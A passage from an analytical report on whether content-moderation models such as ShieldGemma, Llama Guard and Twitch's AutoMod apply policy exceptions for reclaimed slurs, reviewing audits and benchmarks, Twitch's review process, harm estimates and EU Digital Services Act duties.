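The change to ShieldGemma's prompt was cleaner. Chance and Chang first gave the model its standard hate speech policy, which names racial slurs as a violation, then added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit.

F1 is a misleading measure here. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a model that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma could therefore have gained simply by becoming more lenient. The average changes in its violation scores give a better picture:

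| Slur | Reclaimed posts | Derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racial slur | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Slur for women | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |

The added line also lowered the scores of derogatory posts, which increases the risk of missing real attacks. Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma became less sensitive overall but no better at telling the two uses apart. That fits the racial slur and the slur for women, but for the slur for gay people, the line probably lowered scores mainly on reclaimed posts. If the posts of each type were spread evenly across the three slurs, the overall averages imply that scores for this slur fell by about 0.22 on reclaimed posts and hardly at all on derogatory ones. The real split was probably less even, so these numbers are rough.

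The audit has no equivalent of the cooking clause, so any added permission might have caused some of the fall in scores. It also didn't test a reversed exception. If reversing the exception had raised scores mainly on reclaimed posts, that would have been much stronger evidence that ShieldGemma applies what the clause permits or forbids.

#### Explanations that repeat the prompt

Chance and Chang's results suggest that asking a model to explain its decision is not a reliable substitute for these comparisons. Under the steered prompt, words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "identity" and "camaraderie", became prominent in the models' explanations. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the steered prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the racial slur was *derogatory*. A model can therefore repeat the language of an exception without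 applying it correctly.

#### Limits of the audit

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models treat reclaimed slurs. A tester can still reuse the method.

Chance and Chang also asked a different question from a platform's, which is whether a post breaks a rule. A model that answered "derogatory" for a complaint about being called a slur might still have allowed the post if they had asked it that question.

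The results for Omni-Moderation are particularly hard to interpret. Chance and Chang say it returns scores for categories such as hate and harassment, but they also report labels and written explanations from it. They mention an "integrated configuration" without making clear which model wrote the text. The category scores are easier to trust. Omni-Moderation often gave posts with reclaimed terms elevated scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory uses of the slur for women hate scores close to zero.

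### Detailed rules and 4,000 Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger share of a real policy. Their September 2026 benchmark, ModerationBench, has four groups of 1,000 Bluesky posts: a random sample, posts Bluesky had moderated, similar posts it had not moderated, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements.

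The models received one of four versions of Bluesky's policy: its label definitions alone, the definitions with the principles behind them, the definitions with detailed rules, or all three. On the random posts, detailed rules roughly halved flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. The principles were longer than the detailed rules but improved the results less consistently, so prompt length probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

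The F1 scores for the random posts depend on very few violations. The researchers judged only 2.7% of those posts unsafe, and the published detection rates are consistent with 24 violating posts, so detecting one more would raise the rate by about four percentage points. The fall in flagging is better supported because it draws on the whole random sample.

#### Specialised models against general ones

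Majumdar and colleagues also compared two specialised safety models with general-purpose models from the same developers. The table gives the results for the random posts.

| Model | Policy supplied | All posts flagged | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 83% | 0.44 |
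| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 88% | 0.35 |

Llama Guard 4 did better with Bluesky's policy than with its own but remained well behind Llama 4 Scout, its base model. This also complicates Chance and Chang's conclusion that Llama Guard 3 can't be steered, since its successor's decisions did change when it received a different policy, though not by enough.

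Shieldstral's result may be partly due to the set-up. Majumdar and colleagues asked it ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm, and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts, and the errors were unrelated, the ten together would flag about 34%. A higher threshold might have helped. Size is another possible explanation, since Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and the Mistral model has 24 billion.

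#### Rules that the models never cited

For the posts that Bluesky had moderated, the researchers asked the models to quote the parts of the policy behind each decision. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%, and neither model cited 40.1%. The models did not necessarily ignore these rules, because the policy also covers topics such as phishing, unauthorised downloads and impersonation, which the sampled categories of harm did not target.

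When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers reviewed such posts and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Many of these posts would belong with the borderline examples in a test of exceptions.

#### Why this is not yet evidence about slurs

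One exception in the detailed rules allows crude language that expresses exasperation or excitement and doesn't attack anyone, and another allows dark humour without a threatening intent. A swear word can be a sensitive term, so the first resembles the exceptions for slurs. But Majumdar and colleagues added all the detailed rules at once. Most of them describe images, such as nudity or wounds, and those rules may account for much of the fall in flagging.

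None of the exceptions in the prompt concerns reclaimed or quoted slurs, and the researchers didn't select posts that use slurs in these ways. A tester could learn more from the benchmark by deleting only the note on crude language and rerunning the posts it covers. If the model then flagged more of those posts but not more real insults, it would have been applying the note.

### Models trained to follow a supplied policy

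In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a deletion test on models that read a list of rules. They took texts that broke one rule and removed only that rule from the list, which made the texts permissible. Qwen3-4B changed its decision to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply user-defined rules, changed its decision in only 36%.

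These rates don't measure how well the models moderate. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 27% on the benchmark, so it was a poor detector even with the full policy. Li and colleagues' test removes a prohibition, which should make a model stop flagging, while the clause test removes an exception, which should make it start. A model that flags nearly everything fails Li and colleagues' test but gives the correct answer when a tester deletes an exception, so it's important to compare that answer with the one it gives under the full policy.

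Changing only the order of the rules also altered many decisions. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2% across three orders. A tester with a long policy should therefore try the exception in several positions, because the model may overlook it in only some of them.

Other researchers have built data in which the correct label changes with the policy. To train *SingGuard* (2026), Ant Group's researchers edited rules, sometimes by adding exemptions, and relabelled the same content each time. On their test with changing rules, SingGuard's accuracy was 74%, compared with 65% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. That test pairs content with rules that match it and rules that don't, so the 74% doesn't measure how well SingGuard applies exemptions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 real posts about hostility between men and women for *Case as Judge*, and 10,000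 of them received a different label after a policy change. With similar data on slurs, a tester could run the clause test on real posts.

#### Policies with exceptions

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested exceptions more directly. Language models wrote 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, and the policies for judging them. At the first level, each policy has about 16 independent rules. The second level adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter, for a total of about 29 rules. The tested model has to list every rule the conversation breaks.

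The table shows how often the list was exactly right. In the second format, the model judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant parts of the policy.

| Model | Whole policy, independent rules | Whole policy, exceptions and conditions | One rule at a time, independent rules | One rule at a time, exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
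| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 46.5% | 42.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 37.5% | 28.4% |

An exactly correct list is a demanding standard. A model that judged each of 29 rules correctly 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get the whole list right in only 41% of conversations. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score of 2% therefore doesn't mean that it misapplied 98% of the exceptions. Its score rose to 42.3% when it was given one rule at a time, which suggests that it can often apply an exception but makes mistakes about how the rules interact in a full policy.

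A model may apply an exception when the prompt contains only the ban on slurs and the exception, but fail to apply it when the prompt contains the platform's complete policy. Testers should run both versions and, if the platform prompts its model with the complete policy, treat the results from that version as the main ones.

Reasoning settings also affect scores, but more reasoning doesn't always help. On the policies with exceptions, GPT-5.5 scored 5.5 points higher at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest, on a measure that gives credit for nearly correct lists. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), however, turning reasoning on raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 under a custom policy for a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film. A good average across policies is therefore weak evidence that a model handles a particular exception well.

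SafePyramid provides only limited evidence about platform exceptions. Its texts are chatbot conversations, not posts. Language models chose the labels by majority vote, and experts checked only a sample, agreeing with over 90% of the labels they checked. Some of its exceptions also impose new duties on the chatbot, whereas an exception for reclaimed slurs only permits their use.

Its error analysis is still useful for a test of slurs. Exceptions were the largest source of errors for most models at the second level, and a common mistake was to apply an exception because a phrase resembled it, even though the context ruled it out. Abusive controls such as "I'm gay, so I can say it: you're a worthless [slur]" could cause the same mistake, so the tester should report the detection rate on them separately.

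## What the results show about compliance

Shukla and colleagues concluded that AutoMod's behaviour contrasts with Twitch's policy. A conclusion like this can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the AutoMod audit supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes flags posts that the exception covers | One flagged example with a sound label | Very probably enough at level 4 |
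| It flags them because of the word | Term pairs that start from a permitted sentence | Indirect evidence |
| It flags them at a certain rate in real use | A random sample of real posts, labelled under the policy | None |
| The platform breaks its own policy | The final outcome, after human review and any appeal | None |

A single valid failure shows that a model sometimes breaks an exception. The audit very probably includes at least one, because AutoMod passed only three of the 200 policy-adherence sentences at level 4. This is a modest claim, though, because any model that classifies millions of posts will eventually make such a mistake.

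A tester has to change the word and keep the rest of the message the same to show that the word caused the flag. The audit's slur swaps did this, but with posts that broke the rules in both versions. The researchers could have added a neutral version of each permitted sentence, such as "All left-handed people should live freely and authentically in their own way". If AutoMod had passed that sentence and held the one about LGBTQ people, the group's name would have been the cause. Sending 200 extra messages would have taken about 15 minutes at the bots' rate.

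The two remaining claims depend on what people write on Twitch and on what happens to a message after AutoMod flags it.

### What happens to a message that AutoMod holds

The basic process dates from AutoMod's launch. According to Twitch's *Moderators are the sword now AutoMod is the shield* (2016), AutoMod notifies the sender that moderators will review the held message. The message stays out of the chat if nobody reviews it.

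Streamers appoint these moderators, who are often long-standing viewers, according to Twitch's guide for streamers, *Moderation and Safety*. They are not Twitch employees. Moderators can also add permitted terms, which AutoMod then lets through. A person may therefore review every held message, but that person works for the channel and may apply stricter standards than Twitch does.

AutoMod is only one of the places where a message can be stopped:

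| Stage | Who sets the standard | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that acts before AutoMod | Twitch | Unclear: the blocked messages never reached the moderators' queue |
| AutoMod | The streamer, using levels that Twitch designed | The channel's moderators |
| Chat filter on a viewer's own screen | The viewer | The viewer, by switching it off |
| Report to Twitch | Twitch | Twitch, if a penalised user appeals |

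In the audit, the viewers' chat filter behaved just like AutoMod at level 4, so some viewers might not see a reclaimed term even if the streamer permitted it.

Twitch's own staff get involved mainly through reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report* (2026) summarises Twitch's figures for 2025. Twitch received 470,558 notices about hate speech and took 45,368 enforcement actions under its rules, with a median review time of less than an hour. It acted on a further 1,662 cases on its own initiative. That number is far too small to include everything AutoMod held, which suggests Twitch doesn't count AutoMod's decisions as its own enforcement.

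#### Changes since the audit

The audit ended in January 2025. That year, Twitch finished introducing prompts that ask users to reconsider a potentially harmful message before sending it. If a prompt appears for a reclaimed slur, the user may delete the message before AutoMod receives it. A test that sends messages through bots could miss this effect.

Twitch has also changed its penalties. Patterson (2026, *Twitch announces major change to bans with two new suspension types*) reported that a suspension for a less severe breach can now restrict only chat or only streaming, whereas earlier suspensions blocked the whole account. This reduces the harm to users from some mistakes by Twitch's staff, but it doesn't affect messages that AutoMod holds.

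Shukla and colleagues sent Twitch their findings before publication, so Twitch has had time to adjust AutoMod. Sending the same 200 sentences again would show whether it did. If AutoMod now allowed them, that would be weak evidence of a general improvement, because Twitch could have set it to ignore those 20 fragments.

### Whether AutoMod contradicts the guidelines

The researchers point out that Twitch's guidelines allow certain terms in empowering or affectionate use, but AutoMod flags harmless sentences with sensitive terms almost every time. A streamer can set AutoMod to permit these terms, but the researchers argue that this would also let people use them to spread hate.

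Only the moderators can tell a proud boast from an insult, because a list of permitted terms is as unable to separate them as a word filter is.

#### AutoMod as the streamer's tool

Twitch could reply that AutoMod doesn't enforce the guidelines. Twitch tells developers that AutoMod withholds messages that may violate "the broadcaster's AutoMod settings", and its guidelines describe the safety tools as a way for streamers to tailor their channel's standards. A streamer with a young audience may want to hold every slur, including reclaimed ones. On this view, holding a message means referring it for a second opinion, not accusing the sender of breaking Twitch's rules.

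The reply is stronger for the 98.5% at level 4 than for the 89.5% at level 2, because a streamer who chooses maximum filtering can expect many harmless messages to be held. Streamers choose how strict AutoMod is, but Twitch decides what each level catches and offers no level designed to hold attacks while allowing affectionate uses.

Twitch also relies on AutoMod more than this reply implies. It expects streamers to use tools such as AutoMod against hateful conduct, and it can suspend those who make no attempt to limit it. Over 80% of channels use AutoMod, according to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*. If most of them use it partly to meet Twitch's expectations, AutoMod's mistakes are hard to dismiss as the streamers' own preferences.

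#### The requirement of clear intent

Twitch could also point out that the exception applies only when the speaker's intent is clear. A single line from a bot with no history offers little evidence of intent, so the clause might call for holding the message until someone who knows the channel can read it.

That defence is reasonable for "You absolute [slur], never change", but not for "All LGBTQ people should live freely", where the intent is very clear and no exception is needed. The defence would matter most in a test of recognised slurs, which the audit didn't include.

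The case that AutoMod respects the platform's exceptions would also be more convincing if it passed messages once their intent became clear. The researchers saw no sign that AutoMod considers earlier messages in a chat, but they checked this only by mixing hateful posts with unrelated benign ones. They didn't test whether a friendly conversation makes AutoMod more lenient towards an affectionate insult.

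#### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to what "we allow" promises. If it means that Twitch won't penalise the speaker, a held message breaks no promise. If it means that the message will appear in chat, every permitted message that stays held counts against Twitch. The audit gives good reason to think that AutoMod is badly suited to applying the exception, but it doesn't show that Twitch breaks its policy under either reading. The following evidence would help:

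| Evidence | Result that would favour the researchers | Result that would favour Twitch |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs sent with AutoMod switched off | Twitch blocks them anyway | They appear in the chat |
| Moderators' decisions on held permitted messages | Most of the messages never appear | Moderators quickly approve nearly all of them |
| Pairs with clear and unclear intent | AutoMod holds both equally often | AutoMod passes the clear version more often |
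| The origin of each channel's AutoMod level | Twitch set it by default | The streamer chose it |
| Penalties and appeals for permitted uses | Twitch penalises users and rejects their appeals | Twitch imposes no penalty or reverses it |

Testing with AutoMod off would give the least ambiguous result. If a clearly permitted message still doesn't appear when every filter is at level 0 and the blocked-term lists are empty, the streamer's settings didn't cause the block. Moderators can't correct the block if the message never reaches their queue. The tester would have to use a slur that Twitch allows in some contexts, because Twitch would be right to block the one it bans outright.

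Moderators' decisions are harder to collect, but Twitch can already notify a channel's software when a moderator decides on a held message. The notice includes the text, the category, the time of the hold and the decision. Streamers who agree to take part could record these notices for several weeks. Reviewers would then label the messages without seeing the moderators' decisions.

The share of permitted messages that never appear depends on both steps:

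share lost = share held × share of held messages that moderators don't approve

If AutoMod holds 89.5% of messages and moderators approve nine in ten of those, about 9% of messages are lost. If moderators approve only two in ten, about 72% are lost. The AutoMod result alone therefore can't show whether the whole process mostly respects the exception or mostly ignores it. Even a high loss wouldn't necessarily mean the exception was ignored, because some moderators will have rejected messages under their channel's own rules.

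The tester should report the median approval delay along with the share of messages approved, because a joke that appears two minutes late in a fast chat has lost its context.

### Why a test rate is not a rate of harm

Suppose one Twitch message in 1,000 is a permitted use of a sensitive term, and AutoMod holds 89.5% of those. A million messages would then include 1,000 permitted uses, and AutoMod would hold 895 of them. The audit provides the 89.5% figure but not the frequency of permitted uses, which affects the number of permitted messages held just as much.

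Tubefilter's *Twitch recaps top trends from the 900 million hours of watch time* (2025) reports 45 billion chat messages on Twitch in 2025. The table applies three guesses to that total, as if every channel used AutoMod at level 2.

| Assumed frequency of permitted sensitive uses | Held per million messages | Held in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 895 | 40 million |
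| 1 in 100 | 8,950 | 403 million |

Older figures allow a rough check. GameDaily.biz's *Twitch releases transparency report outlining policy enforcement* reports that AutoMod and streamers' blocked terms together removed 160 million of the 57 billion messages sent in 2020, or about 2,800 per million. The rate in the last row of the table is more than three times that, so it is probably far too high. In the middle row, the rate of holds on permitted uses is nearly a third of the 2020 rate for all removals, which also seems high but isn't impossible.

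The check is rough because Twitch and its users have changed since 2020. The old total also includes channels that didn't use AutoMod, and it may leave out messages that moderators approved. Still, the check shows that multiplying a test rate by a guess can produce absurd totals.

The 89.5% figure may not hold in real chats either, because a few terms probably account for most permitted uses there, and AutoMod may treat those terms quite differently from the rest.

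#### What a sample of real posts would need

Majumdar and colleagues show how much the choice of posts affects the result. In their random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Bluesky's own moderation had flagged 0.6%, or about six posts, which is too few to estimate how often its flags are wrong. The researchers also examined a separate set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated and judged 16.3% of them to be safe.

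The 16.3% is the share of flags that were wrong, so it doesn't measure how often permitted posts were flagged. The researchers also picked equal numbers of posts from nine categories of harm, so the share of wrong flags may differ in Bluesky's ordinary traffic.

For Twitch, finding 200 permitted uses at a frequency of one in 1,000 would mean reading about 200,000 random messages. A more practical method has four steps:

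1. Record all messages from a random sample of channels, including those that AutoMod held.
2. Search them for a fixed list of sensitive terms.
3. Have reviewers label a random selection of the matches under Twitch's policy.
4. Calculate the frequency of permitted uses and the share of them that AutoMod held.

The first step requires the streamers' consent because held messages don't appear in the public chat. Streamers who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the result might not be perfectly representative.

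The tester should also report results by type of channel. If permitted sensitive uses make up one message in 50 on a channel with many LGBTQ+ viewers, and AutoMod holds 89.5% of them, it would hold nearly 18,000 permitted messages per million. An average across all of Twitch would hide this effect on the viewers whom an exception for reclaimed slurs is meant to protect.

### What EU law requires

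In the European Union, fair enforcement is partly a legal duty. Three articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) are directly relevant to tests of platform exceptions.

| Article | Duty | Who it covers | Does it cover Twitch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Apply and enforce the terms of service fairly | All intermediary services, including platforms | Yes |
| 15 | Publish yearly reports with indicators of automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate | All intermediary services except most small companies | Yes |
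| 37 | Undergo a yearly independent audit | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | No, as of April 2026 |

#### Fair enforcement

Article 14, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires services to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they enforce their restrictions, and to respect users' fundamental rights. The article sets no maximum error rate, so a wrongful-flag rate of 20% is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. A large difference in that rate between permitted uses by different groups could be relevant evidence that enforcement isn't objective.

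It is still unclear how far users can rely on this duty. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that Article 14 could in principle bring fundamental rights into the relationship between a platform and its users, but only if regulators and courts interpret it in line with European and international human rights standards.

Article 14 may not cover AutoMod, because it concerns restrictions that the provider itself imposes and enforces. Twitch could again argue that a hold only applies the streamer's settings. A critic could answer that Twitch designed the levels and expects streamers to use them. The filter that acts before AutoMod would be easier to challenge, because streamers have no control over it.

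#### Error rates

An error rate published under Article 15 may be of little use for judging whether a model respects exceptions. An overall rate combines all kinds of decisions, and permitted uses of slurs are too rare to affect it much.

A regulator checking whether a moderation model respects exceptions would have to ask how often it wrongly flags permitted uses of sensitive terms and how often it detects prohibited uses of the same terms. A platform could measure both rates with generated examples, without a long search for rare posts. The results would describe only the test set, so the platform should report them separately from error rates in real use.

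Twitch has also signed the EU's voluntary code on illegal hate speech. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), monitoring in late 2025 measured whether platforms reviewed most notices of alleged illegal hate speech within 24 hours. It did not test whether platforms respected their own exceptions, so a platform could pass even if it wrongly removed every reclaimed slur. Twitch took part but received no relevant notices.

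#### Independent audits

The yearly audits cover Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and other designated services. The platforms must give auditors access to relevant data, which could include review decisions and appeals that outside researchers never see. Auditors are therefore much better placed to judge whether a platform breaks its own policy.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436*, which governs these audits, lets auditors use experiments and checks of algorithmic systems. A set of permitted examples and violating controls would fit that description. It is unclear whether any published audit has used generated examples.

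An auditor of Instagram could submit generated examples of reclaimed use to the moderation model, then sample real posts containing the same slurs from Meta's records and follow each one through review and appeal. The generated examples would show which slurs and which conditions lead to errors, and the records would show how often errors affect users and whether Meta corrects them.

Moderation results can look considerably different after users' disputes are resolved. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Users tend to dispute decisions they think are wrong, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all moderation decisions are mistaken.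 The disputes also covered many subjects besides slurs.
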